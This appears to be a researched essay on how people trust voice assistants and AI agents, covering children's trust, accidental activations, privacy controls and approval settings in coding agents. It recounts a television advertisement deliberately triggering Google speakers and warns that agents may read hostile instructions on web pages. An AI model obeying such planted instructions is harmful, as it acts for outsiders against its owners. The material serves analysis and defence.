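The girl was safe because she knew better and had an adult nearby. Selective trust would not have protected her, because even if Alexa had answered her last hundred questions correctly, she would have had no warning about this one.

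The kindergarten experiments also suggest that safety lessons help protect children. When Mou and colleagues repeated the experiments with a male stranger, all 34 children who refused to leave with him had learned about abduction both at home and at school, compared with 6 of the 23 who went. Older children also refused more often, so age may explain part of the difference. Still, a child can follow a rule such as "never put anything metal near an outlet" without having to decide whether to trust whoever suggests breaking it.

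Livdahl planned to turn on Alexa's children's mode. XDA Developers cautions that even this mode contains a lot of third-party content that Amazon might not have checked.

### Children and assistants built on language models

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence about newer assistants such as Alexa+. Haber and colleagues read scripted explanations aloud, and Geng and colleagues decided in advance which informants would be accurate. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children pictures of robots in *The Minds That Matter*. All three teams controlled what the machine said or how they described it, whereas a language model composes its own answers and can be right about one question and wrong about the next.

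Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi strengthen the evidence that children learn to choose an informant to suit the subject. They described identical-looking robots to 287 children aged six to nine. They said one could remember things and make choices, another could feel love and know what was mean, and another could feel hunger and pain. In the last of their three studies, children trusted the thinking robot over the feeling one on factual matters but not on social ones. Children's opinions of the robots began to differ between the ages of seven and eight, about the age at which the children Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch studied separated facts from personal matters.

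Children may find a language-model assistant harder to classify. It can explain how fish breathe and then respond warmly to a child who has had a bad day, so it may seem to have both kinds of mind. The children in these experiments had simpler choices, because each robot had one strength and the human informant was the experimenter's friend.

Haber and colleagues' results weaken the suggestion from the study of 30 children that young children ask an assistant questions without favouring its answers. They also make it hard to claim that children in general distrust assistants, as the title of Basu's article does. The four-year-olds in Geng and colleagues' study distrusted an assistant only after it had been wrong. Most likely, young children start out willing to believe an assistant and trust it less when they notice it has made a mistake.

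If so, language models could make children's trust less well calibrated even while making fewer mistakes. Older assistants often failed in ways a five-year-old could notice, by saying "I don't know" or answering a different question. A language model can try to answer almost anything a child asks, and its wrong explanations tend to sound as complete as its right ones. A child who had learned to reject circular explanations like "the lights turn on because the switch is turned on" would not have that clue when an assistant gave a fluent but wrong account of electricity.

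## What happened when assistants acted on commands nobody meant to give?

Usually very little happened. A light came on, and the speaker sent a few seconds of sound to a company's server and then stopped. Occasionally, an assistant carried out a command that nobody had given. In the best-known case, Amazon said the assistant had asked for approval first and mistaken background conversation for a yes.

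### Act, ask or give up

Speech-recognition software produces a guess at the words and often a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the guess is to be right. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, explain how a program can use the score to choose between four responses. For the request "Text Anna that I'm running late", these might be:

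| Confidence | Response | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Reject | "Sorry, I didn't understand that." |
| Middling | Confirm explicitly | "Text Anna that you're running late. Shall I send it?" |
| High | Confirm implicitly | "Sending it to Anna." |
| Very high | Act without confirming | A short tone |

With an explicit confirmation, the assistant waits for an answer before acting, so a user can stop a mistake by saying no. With an implicit confirmation, the assistant states its interpretation of the command and carries on unless the user objects. A speaker that replies "Ten minutes, starting now" is confirming a timer implicitly.

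Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide from a company that makes speech software for businesses, warns developers that unnecessary questions can double the length of an exchange. But users may miss a mistake in an implicit confirmation, or not know how to correct it. Nuance therefore advises developers to confirm explicitly when confidence is low and before a payment or anything else the program can't undo.

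A little algebra shows why. Let p be the chance that the program has understood correctly, C the cost of a wrong action and k the cost of bothering the user with a question. If the question always exposes a mistake, it saves (1 − p)C on average, so asking pays when

(1 − p)C > k, or p < 1 − k/C.

Suppose that asking a question causes 0.2 units of irritation, playing the wrong song causes 1 unit, and texting the wrong person causes 20. The program should then ask before playing a song only if it is less than 80% sure of the request, and before sending a text if it is less than 99% sure.

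But asking doesn't always reveal a mistake. If it reveals only a share c of mistakes, asking is worthwhile when c(1 − p)C > k. When nobody hears the question, c is zero, so asking achieves nothing, however serious the mistake.

Developers can also leave out the confirmation question. By default, Nuance's software never asks users to confirm, according to Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation*, so it accepts guesses made with middling confidence unless a developer changes the setting.

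A confidence score also can't catch every unintended command, because it measures how well the sound fits the words. An actor on television who clearly says "Alexa, order a pizza" will get a high score even if nobody in the room wants to order one.

### How often speakers woke by mistake

Two teams measured false activations in laboratories at about the same time. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to seven smart speakers and used a camera to detect when the speakers' lights came on. The 12 shows contained more than a million words. The researchers played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and counted an activation as false if the subtitles around that moment didn't contain the wake word.

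Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, taped light sensors to 11 smart speakers in a soundproof room and played 13 days of English audio from television shows, news and speech research recordings. They then replayed each passage suspected of waking a speaker ten times, and two people checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

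| Wake word | False activations in 13 days of audio (Schönherr) | Highest hourly rate with any one show (Dubois) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cortana | About 200 | 0.93 |
| Alexa | About 100 | 0.38 |
| Computer | About 80 | 0.64 |
| Amazon | About 60 | 0.56 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.95 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | About 20 | 0.60 |
| Hey Siri | Fewer than 10 | 0.58 |

("Computer", "Amazon" and "Echo" are alternatives that owners of an Echo can choose instead of "Alexa". For these four wake words, the last column gives the worse of two models.)

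Both teams found that Microsoft's Cortana woke too easily, but agreed on little else. "Echo" was the best of Amazon's four wake words in one study and had the worst single result in the other. Schönherr and colleagues judged Apple's speaker one of the most robust, but in Dubois's American tests it woke falsely at 51 different points, almost as many as Cortana's 54.

The methods may explain part of this. Most of the false activations Dubois and colleagues recorded occurred in fewer than a quarter of replays. Schönherr and colleagues kept only false activations they could reproduce at least once, and they found Apple's and Microsoft's less repeatable than Amazon's and Google's. Either way, the figures are a poor basis for choosing a brand.

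These numbers give a rough idea of how often a speaker might activate by mistake in a home. About 100 false activations in 13 days of audio is roughly one every three hours, so a household that has the television on for three hours a day might have one a day. The true figure would probably be lower, because Schönherr and colleagues played each recording twice and some passages may have woken the speaker only once. The numbers also come from speakers sold in 2019 and 2020, which were tested with scripted or recorded speech rather than live conversation at home.

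Many of the sounds were similar enough to a wake word to make the mistake understandable. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" was mistaken for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also woke Alexa. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, is likely to wake an Echo that listens for "Amazon". But in many other cases Dubois and colleagues couldn't find any resemblance, or couldn't wake the speaker by repeating the line themselves. This would have made it hard for owners to learn which words to avoid.

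Most false activations lasted only a few seconds, but one in ten on Apple's speaker lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough to record something private.

Schönherr and colleagues also took apart the software of an early Echo. The speaker woke when its wake-word detector gave a score above 0.57 out of 1, or above 0.43 if music was playing. Amazon could have prevented many false activations by raising these thresholds, but the Echo would then have failed to respond to its owner more often. People in Baughan's survey thought worse of an assistant that missed its wake word than of one that woke by mistake. A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has reason to let its speakers wake too easily.

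In May 2017, Amazon added another check to limit the damage from false activations. After an Echo woke up, a more powerful program on Amazon's servers analyzed the same sound and stopped the speaker if it didn't detect the wake word. This took one or two seconds. For most wake words, the server software repeated the speaker's mistake about half the time, but Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations. Checking the same sound again can therefore catch most false activations if the software is good enough.

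### A conversation about hardwood floors

In May 2018 a man in Seattle phoned his employer's home in Portland, Oregon, and told the family to unplug their Alexa devices. He had received recordings from inside their house. The family didn't believe him until he mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors, according to KIRO 7, the Seattle television station that broke the story.

Amazon's explanation lists four mistakes in a row:

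1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. The software took what the family said next as a request to send a message, and Alexa asked, "To whom?"
3. It took more of the conversation as the name of someone in the contact list, and Alexa asked whether that name was right.
4. It took yet more of the conversation as the word "right", and sent the recording.

Danielle, the wife, disputed part of this, telling KIRO 7 that the device had never announced it was about to send anything. Both accounts could be true, since the family had a device in every room and the questions may have come from one they weren't near or been too quiet to notice.

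The question about the name was an explicit confirmation, the strongest kind in Jurafsky and Martin's scheme. It would have worked against an ordinary misunderstanding, because somebody who had asked Alexa to message Anna and heard a different name would have said no. But Danielle and her husband hadn't asked for anything, so they had no reason to expect a question. The answer came from the same conversation that had woken the speaker.

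The four mistakes were much more likely to occur together than if they had been independent. With an independent chance of 1 in 100 for each, all four would occur once in 100 million tries. But a conversation near enough to wake an Echo is probably still going on a few seconds later, when Alexa asks its question. The software's task is also easier by then, because it is listening for a name on a list or a word of agreement, and people often say "right".

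Amazon called the event "extremely rare", and for any one household it surely was, but it could still happen repeatedly across all households. If 50 million speakers each woke by mistake once a day, and the conversation that followed got through the remaining three steps only one time in a billion, a private recording would still go out about every 20 days. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* mentions a man in North Carolina who had reported a year earlier that his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

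Danielle unplugged everything, including the devices that ran her heating, lights and security system. Amazon offered to disable only Alexa's communication features so she could keep the rest, but she wanted a refund and said she would never plug the device in again "because I can't trust it".

Most of the users Baughan interviewed had reacted less drastically, giving up only the task that had gone wrong. That strategy offers little protection against an assistant that acts unasked. A person who stops dictating messages after a bad experience is safe from misheard dictation, but Danielle hadn't been dictating a message. Disabling the feature would have prevented another stray message, but she still wouldn't have known what else the speaker might do by mistake.

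### A dollhouse, a thermostat and a hamburger

In other cases the assistant recognised the words, but they came from someone other than its user. In 2016 the American radio programme *Morning Edition* ran a story about the Echo that included the words "Alexa, turn on CNN. Set the temperature to 70 degrees." WHYY reports that some listeners' Echos responded and one listener's thermostat changed.

The most famous case began in Dallas in January 2017. According to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, six-year-old Brooke Neitzel asked her family's Echo Dot for a dollhouse and cookies, and both arrived the next morning. The family hadn't turned on any purchase controls.

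Snopes, a fact-checking site, doubted the story. In a log the girl's mother showed reporters, Alexa appeared to have replied that it couldn't find an answer. Snopes tried the girl's words on two devices. The responses included songs by the band Bauhaus, and Snopes couldn't place any order without first saying yes to a question. Amazon told Adweek that the girl would have had to request each item and then confirm it.

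That argument is weaker than it sounds, because confirmation protects against an assistant that has misunderstood the speaker but does nothing when the speaker means the request and isn't entitled to spend the money. A child who wants a dollhouse may well say yes when the assistant offers her one, and then say yes to the cookies.

A television station in San Diego covered the story of a little girl and a dollhouse ordered through Alexa, and presenter Jim Patton remarked, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Viewers complained that their own Echos had then tried to order dollhouses. *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) cites a report of "a handful" of such attempts, and Patton didn't think any had gone through. Snopes found no confirmed orders, although many news outlets had reported that viewers received dollhouses.

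If so, the confirmation step probably prevented unintended purchases in San Diego. Patton's remark could start an order, but someone still had to approve it. The viewers noticed the problem because they could hear their speakers responding to the television, whereas the family in Portland noticed nothing.

In April 2017, Burger King deliberately set off Google Home speakers with a 15-second television advertisement. In it, an actor dressed as an employee tells viewers he doesn't have time to list the ingredients of a Whopper. *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes how he then looks into the camera and says, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Speakers near the television read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the burger.

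Google's software had no reason to ask for confirmation, because the words were clear and answering a question about a hamburger seems harmless. But an outsider had used the speaker to extend an advertisement for free. Because anyone can edit Wikipedia, other strangers could also have changed what the speaker read out. The danger is greater for agents that read web pages and messages, which can contain hostile instructions.

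The assistants could have ignored unfamiliar voices, but the companies designed smart speakers to work for guests as well as owners. Schönherr and colleagues explain that voice profiles, which let an assistant recognize members of a household, didn't affect whether a speaker woke up. They only helped the assistant choose whose music or calendar to use.

### Codes, voices and returns

Amazon developed a separate defence to stop television from activating its speakers. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo they tested stored acoustic fingerprints of 50 recordings, mostly advertisements for Amazon products, and received about 40 new ones a week. If it recognized one, it didn't respond. Amazon's servers compared audio with a larger collection. They could also identify live broadcasts, because when an identical sound activates thousands of speakers at the same moment, it almost certainly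 comes from a broadcast.

This method can't help with a private conversation, because only one smart speaker hears it. It also creates a privacy problem: the Echo reported its matches to Amazon, and Schönherr and colleagues warn that the company could use them to work out what people watch.

Owners could require a spoken four-digit code for purchases. The speaker hears the code through the same microphone as everything else, but a code is safer than Alexa's question in Portland because people say "right" all the time in conversation and almost never say four particular digits. Even if somebody happened to say four random digits at that moment, they would match only one time in 10,000. A code is therefore good protection against chatter and television, but not against a child who has heard a parent say it.

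Amazon later offered to limit orders to voices it recognized. That would stop a visitor or a presenter from ordering, but the limit doesn't apply to digital purchases such as Kindle books and Prime videos, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Schönherr and colleagues write that voice profiles aren't a security feature, because a recording or a similar voice can fool them. Owners could also turn off voice purchasing.

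All of these protections required the owner to act. In January 2017, Amazon shipped Echos with voice ordering turned on and the code turned off, according to Gizmodo. Android Police also describes a default setting that lets anyone order. The parents in Dallas added a code only after the dollhouse arrived, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

Even owners who think about security may not like the code. For *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks*, Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz interviewed 16 Alexa users about four risky situations. The users worried mainly about other people listening in, so they distrusted a secret they had to say aloud. They would have preferred voice recognition if they could trust it, and their preferences depended on where they were and who was with them.

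Amazon also offered free returns on physical goods that people had ordered by accident. This may have been the most useful remedy, because it needed no preparation and worked whatever had caused the order. In the algebra above, free returns lower C, the cost of a wrong action, so the assistant needs to ask about fewer purchases. They can't do the same for messages, since the man in Seattle had already heard the recording by the time he could delete it.

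A better safeguard for messages would be an approval that conversation can't imitate, such as pressing a button. *Authentication methods for voice services on smart speakers* (Renz, Neff and colleagues, 2023) studied six methods, including confirmation through an app, with an online survey of 696 people and a laboratory test with 18. If Alexa had required a tap on a phone, nobody in Portland could have approved the message by talking about floors. But people often use voice assistants because their hands are busy, and they would have to stop and find the phone to approve each message.

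## Did people use the records and controls they were given?

People mostly did not use them. Amazon and Google let owners view a history log of their recorded commands, delete entries from it, and mute the speaker's microphones with a button. In the survey that accompanied Ammari's command logs, about 70% of respondents knew of the history log, according to Mozilla. More than a quarter didn't know they could delete entries, and only about 11% had viewed or deleted any.

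Owners could use the log to find out why Alexa had played the wrong song or to see what Amazon had kept. They used it much more to check on the assistant than to check on the company.

### Owners meet their own recordings

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers about their own recordings, whereas most privacy surveys ask for opinions in the abstract. Participants installed a browser extension that fetched their stored commands and presented five at random during the survey. The researchers never had access to the recordings. When the study ran in February 2019, the median participant had owned a speaker for 14 months and had 1,850 stored interactions.

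Before showing any recordings, the survey asked what participants knew and had done:

| | Owners, out of 116 |
| --- | --- |
| Knew that the company kept recordings indefinitely | 56 |
| Knew of the page where they could review them | 51 |
| Had reviewed any | 37 |
| Knew that they could delete recordings there | 28 |
| Had deleted any | 9 |
| Deleted them regularly | 1 |

Most of the others thought the company kept their audio only temporarily. People who had looked at their history usually did so out of curiosity, or because Alexa had given a strange answer and they wanted to see what it had heard. Checking the history after a strange answer is a good way to calibrate trust, since the transcript shows whether the assistant misheard the words or misunderstood the request.

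Participants were less relaxed about storage when they considered a specific recording. They found it acceptable for the company to keep 90.8% of the recordings for a week but only 57.7% for a year, and they called permanent storage unacceptable for 47.4%. Nearly two thirds said companies should keep such data for a fixed period, and the median period they named was 28 days. Recordings of children's voices bothered them most. One parent hadn't known that the recordings were stored and was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice".

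Fifty-two people would have deleted at least one of the recordings they saw if given the option. Only nine had ever deleted anything, so at least 43 had never deleted a recording despite having one they would have removed. Agreeing to a deletion in a survey is easier than finding the page for doing it, but a gap this large suggests that how rarely owners deleted recordings was a poor guide to what they wanted.

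The sample probably understates concern about privacy, because people who worry a lot about it are less likely to buy a smart speaker or install a stranger's browser extension.

### Why the button stayed unpressed

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, looked for reasons. In July 2017 they had 17 owners around an American university town keep a diary for a week. Owners noted when they used the speaker, when it activated by accident and when they thought of using it but didn't, which might be a sign of caution. The researchers then interviewed the owners at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided against it for reasons other than price alone.

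Nobody wrote in their diary about doing anything to protect their privacy. Six owners had noticed false activations and found them funny. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them mainly to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Four pointed out that walking over to press a button defeats the purpose of a device that works by voice. Some tried to mute the device by voice, which didn't work. Others assumed the button silenced the loudspeaker, as the mute button on a television remote does.

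Several owners also doubted that the button did anything. When asked how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine first thought of unplugging it. One said unplugging was safer because "I don't know what that button is doing behind the scenes". I find this sensible, because a speaker without power can't record, while a muted one could stop answering and still be recording.

Fifteen of the 17 owners knew of the history log, but only one had deleted anything from it. Eleven had read it to see what they had said or to find amusing exchanges. One kept the log as a souvenir of how their children spoke when they were small, and another read it to see what house sitters had asked for. The house sitters probably could not see the owner's requests. In Malkin's sample, more than half of those who reviewed their history found recordings of other people. Whoever controls the log can therefore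 use it to monitor the rest of the household as well as the assistant.

Owners and non-owners differed more in what they thought of the companies than in what they knew about speakers. Nine non-owners saw too little use for a speaker. The other eight refused on privacy grounds and didn't expect the companies to keep to their terms of service. Both owners and non-owners were unsure when a speaker was recording, but owners tended to give the company the benefit of the doubt. They said they had nothing to hide, that Amazon would lose customers if it misbehaved, or that recording everything would take too much storage.

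The last argument is weaker than it sounds. A year of continuous audio, compressed to 16 kilobits a second, takes up about 63 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Storing this for every household would be expensive, but Lau and colleagues point out that a company could collect everything about particular people if compelled to.

People chose for themselves whether to buy a speaker, so the interviews can't show whether owners bought one out of trust or found reasons to trust the company afterward.

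### Trusting the speaker and trusting the company

Trusting a device to do what its owner asks is different from trusting the company with the recording afterwards. Daily use gives owners a lot of evidence about the device's competence but almost none about the company, because a speaker can set every timer correctly whether or not a stranger later listens to the request.

The owners in Lau's study filled this gap with experience from elsewhere. One trusted Google because they had used its products for years and couldn't find a time when it had broken their trust. But a company can mishandle data for years without its customers noticing, so this owner's experience mostly shows that nobody had told them of a problem.

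In April 2019, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon employed people to listen to Alexa recordings and transcribe them. *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I.* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that there were thousands of them. In July, a contractor told The Guardian that reviewers of Siri recordings regularly heard medical consultations, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. The most sensitive recordings came from false activations, which were especially common on the Apple Watch, although Siri's stock reply when asked if it was always listening was "I only listen when you're talking to me." Apple's privacy documents hadn't said that people reviewed recordings, and users could avoid it only by turning Siri off.

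Apple apologised in August, and its *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) reported that less than 0.2% of requests were reviewed. One person's risk could still be high, because it grew with each request. If the rate was the full 0.2%, someone who had made 1,850 requests, like the median owner in Malkin's study, would have had about a 98% chance that a reviewer heard at least one.

None of the tools owners had would have told them who had listened to their recordings. The history log listed what the assistant had recorded, but not who had heard it. Two months before the first disclosure, Malkin's participants already objected to human review for 31.3% of their recordings, and to review by a computer program for 15.3%.

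The companies then changed their settings in different ways. Apple stopped keeping audio by default and let only its own employees review recordings, and only those of users who had opted in. Google also apologised and made human review opt-in, according to MarTech's *Google sorry about audio review scandal, details privacy changes for Assistant* (2019). Amazon considered opting everyone out but decided to let users opt out themselves, because it regarded human review as critical to improving Alexa, according to a GeekWire report summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If owners rarely open the settings, Apple's users gained protection without doing anything, while most Amazon users' recordings could still be reviewed.

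A 2023 case cast doubt on whether Alexa's delete function worked. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that Amazon had repeatedly assured parents and other users that they could delete voice recordings, but kept some of the data for years and used it to improve Alexa. When parents deleted a child's recordings, transcripts of what the child had said remained in some of Amazon's databases. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* adds that Amazon sometimes failed to honour a deletion request and did not notify the user.

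Amazon paid $25 million to settle. The court order prohibits the company from misrepresenting how it keeps and deletes voice data, and requires it to delete children's profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent asks to keep them.

If the allegations are right, the most careful parents had the most misplaced trust. Parents who deleted their child's recordings had good reason to believe they were gone and no way to check, while those who never opened the log might have vaguely assumed that Amazon kept everything. One non-owner in Lau's study had made a similar point, that the history log might show only voice commands and leave out other conversations. Three owners took the same log as proof that the speaker recorded nothing else, but it can't prove that because the company itself writes the log.

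### What people did afterwards

There is little evidence that owners changed their habits. After learning from Malkin's survey what the companies kept, 23.8% of participants said they intended to do something to protect their privacy, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. Before the survey, 18.6% had taken steps to protect their privacy, and only about 5% mentioned the mute button.

The lawsuit that followed the Siri disclosures provides a much larger number, but it is harder to interpret. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), a US federal court in California approved a $95 million settlement for people whose private conversations Siri had recorded by mistake since September 2014. Apple denied wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?*. Levine's *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) reports that about 2.19 million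 of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people filed claims. They received about $8 per device.

The 2.6% claim rate is weak evidence that people were indifferent. Claimants had to affirm under oath that Siri had activated by mistake during a private conversation, and many people had no way of knowing whether it had. They could get at most $20 per device. According to Fortune (2025), court documents had predicted a claim rate of only 3% to 5%.

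In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that kept voice recordings out of its cloud by processing commands on the speaker. Amazon said that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the cloud, and that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting. But Newsday reported that the setting had worked on only three models, in the United States and in English. If only 5% of Amazon's customers could use it, Amazon's figure would mean that less than 0.6% of those customers did, which is twenty times higher but still very low.

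Owners could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings after processing them. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* reports that this choice turned off Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. Amazon also uses Voice ID to limit purchases to known voices, so owners who wanted both protections apparently had to pick one.

Amazon explained this change by saying it was concentrating on the privacy controls its customers used most. But a control that is hard to find and works on few devices will attract few users, and the company can then cite that low number when it removes it.

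### Resignation or indifference?

One explanation for this disuse is that people knew the stakes were low. Of Malkin's participants, 71.7% had never had a privacy concern about their speaker. All 19 people who knew they could delete recordings but had never done so said there was nothing they needed to delete. One said their household's uses of Alexa were "extremely mundane". Going through the entries also takes time. At five seconds each, 1,850 entries would take more than two and a half hours.

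The other explanation is resignation, the belief that privacy is already lost and no setting will bring it back. Eleven of the owners in Lau's study said they had traded privacy for convenience or were willing to, and many of them didn't sound pleased about it. Two had once gone to great lengths to avoid services that collected their data, but one of them found this so inconvenient that they gave up and bought a Google phone. Another owner wished they had privacy but had accepted that not having it was "just going to be a part of life".

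Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* suggests that some people may instead have wanted privacy controls but found the existing ones unusable. Better controls might not be enough, though. Lau and colleagues recommended letting people manage privacy by voice, but the privacy-related voice commands that Herakovic (2021) tested in a University of Michigan thesis were ineffective.

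Malkin's numbers suggest that ignorance explains more of the disuse than indifference or resignation. Of the 116 owners, 88 didn't know they could delete recordings from the review page, so we can't infer their attitude from the fact that they didn't. Indifference best explains the disuse among those who did know, since none of them said deleting was pointless. Resignation may still explain some of the ignorance. Five of Lau's owners deliberately avoided thinking about privacy, and they tended not to know about the controls. One said they were afraid to look into the subject because of what they might find.

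Interest in automatic deletion also suggests that people weren't simply indifferent. In Malkin's survey, 77.8% said they would probably turn it on, including people who thought their recordings were harmless. People may care enough to change one setting even if they wouldn't spend an evening reading old commands.

The indifference was also more reasonable for some recordings than for others. Participants judged about one recording in ten to be unintentional, so the median owner would have had roughly 200 that nobody meant to make. Most were probably noise or scraps of talk. But if one recording in 1,000 contained something the owner would hate a stranger to hear, a log of 1,850 recordings would have an 84% chance of containing at least one. Someone who checked five at random would have only a 0.5% chance of finding one, and would conclude that the log was mundane.

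## Which of these patterns appear again with AI agents?

Some of these patterns appear again, but most of those do so only partly. People give a coding agent more freedom as they gain experience with it, and they revise their opinion of an AI system too slowly. It is less clear whether they hold back from using agents when a mistake would be serious, as they did with voice assistants.

### The same assistants, rebuilt

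The closest comparison is between the old assistants and their replacements. Alexa+ has been reaching homes since March 2025, according to Consumer Reports (2025), and Google is moving its speakers to Gemini for Home. Apple's rebuilt Siri, Siri AI, came out only in September 2026, so nobody has had time to follow its users for long.

Amazon has several help pages on what Alexa+ does before it books something, including *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*, *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* and *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*. It has also described how food orders work and keeps a guide to Alexa for Shopping, the version in its store.

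| Task | What happens before Alexa acts |
| --- | --- |
| Ordering food | The user sees every item, its price and the total |
| Booking a ride | The user confirms or edits the ride, and the ride company charges their default card |
| Booking a local service, such as a manicure | The user confirms the details |
| Reserving a restaurant table | The user lets Alexa share profile details with the reservation service |
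| Recurring shopping | Alexa can fill the cart, but the user checks out |
| Buying something at a target price | The user names the item and price in advance, and Alexa buys it when the price drops |

Most of these steps give the user a chance to stop a mistake before it costs anything. With the last one, the user approves the purchase in advance. Someone who tells Alexa to buy certain headphones when they are 30% off has already chosen the product and the price, which limits what can go wrong, but they may have bought a pair elsewhere by the time the price falls.

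Amazon goes further and says that when an oven breaks, Alexa+ will be able to find a repair service on the web, log in, arrange the visit and report back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". In Luger and Sellen's interviews, by contrast, phone calls were the task people most often refused to hand over.

The old failure to verify who is speaking has also returned, so a child can confirm an order as easily as a parent can. techyes' *Amazon alexa plus ai agent features hands on* describes a test in which Alexa+ found concert tickets at $98.15 each and led the reviewer to a checkout button with the card details already filled in. The reviewer cancelled. Later that day, the Alexa app warned that anyone with access to the household's devices could order tickets, and the reviewer wished for a PIN.

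### Do owners hand over more than before?

Amazon's figures suggest that these patterns do appear again with AI agents, but the figures are hard to interpret. Nine months after launching the rebuilt Alexa, Amazon reported twice as many conversations, three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests. Amazon (2026) reported in October that hundreds of millions of people were using the new Alexa, and that they spoke to it two to three times as much as before and gave it harder tasks.

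The purchases are the best sign of greater delegation, but they may still come from a small share of conversations. If one conversation in 100 used to end in a purchase, doubling the conversations and tripling the purchases would raise that to three in 200, or 1.5%. Purchases also started from a low base if The Information was right that only about 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice in the first part of 2018. They could triple because a few keen shoppers buy more often, even if nobody else starts to buy.

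Recipe requests grew even faster, and a poor recipe does little harm. Amazon reported that part of the biggest lesson from early users was that they "continue to rely on Alexa as they always did". Millions of those users had asked to join before the general release, so they weren't typical.

Owners may also be buying more because they can check more of the options themselves. Amazon has redesigned shopping on its Echo Show devices, which have screens, so that customers can browse and compare products as they would in the app, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). People who wouldn't let the old Alexa choose a product for them might use the new one to compare several, which would raise sales without raising trust in Alexa's judgement.

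Amazon told Modern Retail (2026) in March that people usually try a new technology and then lose interest, but that use of Alexa+ kept growing. This would differ from earlier patterns, since Amazon's own documents had recorded new owners leaving within two weeks, and the older adults in Pradhan's study used their speakers less each week. But an average across all customers can't show whether customers are still losing interest, because it can rise when enthusiasts talk to Alexa much more while others gradually stop using it.

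The numbers for Alexa for Shopping are larger still. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported more than 350 million users over 12 months (Retail Dive, 2026), and the company's figure had passed 400 million by the end of October (Constantin, 2026). But since May, customers have been able to reach the assistant by typing a question into Amazon's main search bar, so someone who asked a single question may count as a user. Jassy also said that US customers who use it spend 40% more per order. The assistant may not have caused the difference, since people planning a large purchase have more reason to ask for advice.

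None of these figures include how many people let Alexa buy something automatically, which would be a far better measure of delegation than how many ask it questions. The habit of keeping assistants to small tasks appears to have partly recurred so far. Owners seem to be adding new requests to their old ones, and most of the additions Amazon describes are conversations, recipes and purchases the owner can inspect first. A study like Ammari's, using logs that owners hand over, could measure how much has changed.

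### More freedom with experience

The best data on whether people trust an agent more as they use it come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and changing software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users could switch to full auto-approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

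| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. For auto-approval, new users have fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users have about 750.

People who give an agent more freedom also interrupt it more because they supervise it differently. When they approve each action, they can stop a bad one by saying no, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch approval off, they can only step in while the agent is running.

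This shift alone could account for the whole increase. Let *a* be the share of turns that run with auto-approval, *x* the share of those turns that users interrupt, and *y* the share they interrupt when they approve each action. The overall interruption rate is then

ax + (1 − a)y.

Suppose that users interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others, regardless of experience. If 20% of turns are auto-approved, the overall interruption rate is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%. If 40% are, it is 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%. The 21% and 1% are invented to fit the overall rates, and Anthropic measured auto-approval by session rather than by turn, but the example shows that interruptions can nearly double without anyone becoming more watchful.

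Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring by people who have learned when to step in. It also says these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder concluded from the same numbers that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

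The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that individual people came to trust Claude more. Some new users presumably stopped using Claude, and they may have been the cautious ones. If 20 of 100 beginners use auto-approval and 50 of the other 80 leave, the share using it rises from 20% to 40% although nobody changed their mind. Others may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session.

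### Was the programmers' trust warranted?

Researchers can't answer this from Anthropic's data. They would need to know how many auto-approved actions were wrong, how many of those mistakes users caught, and what harm the rest did. Interruptions are a poor substitute for these figures. The most common reason for one was to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked (32%), but another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. An uninterrupted turn may still contain a mistake that nobody noticed.

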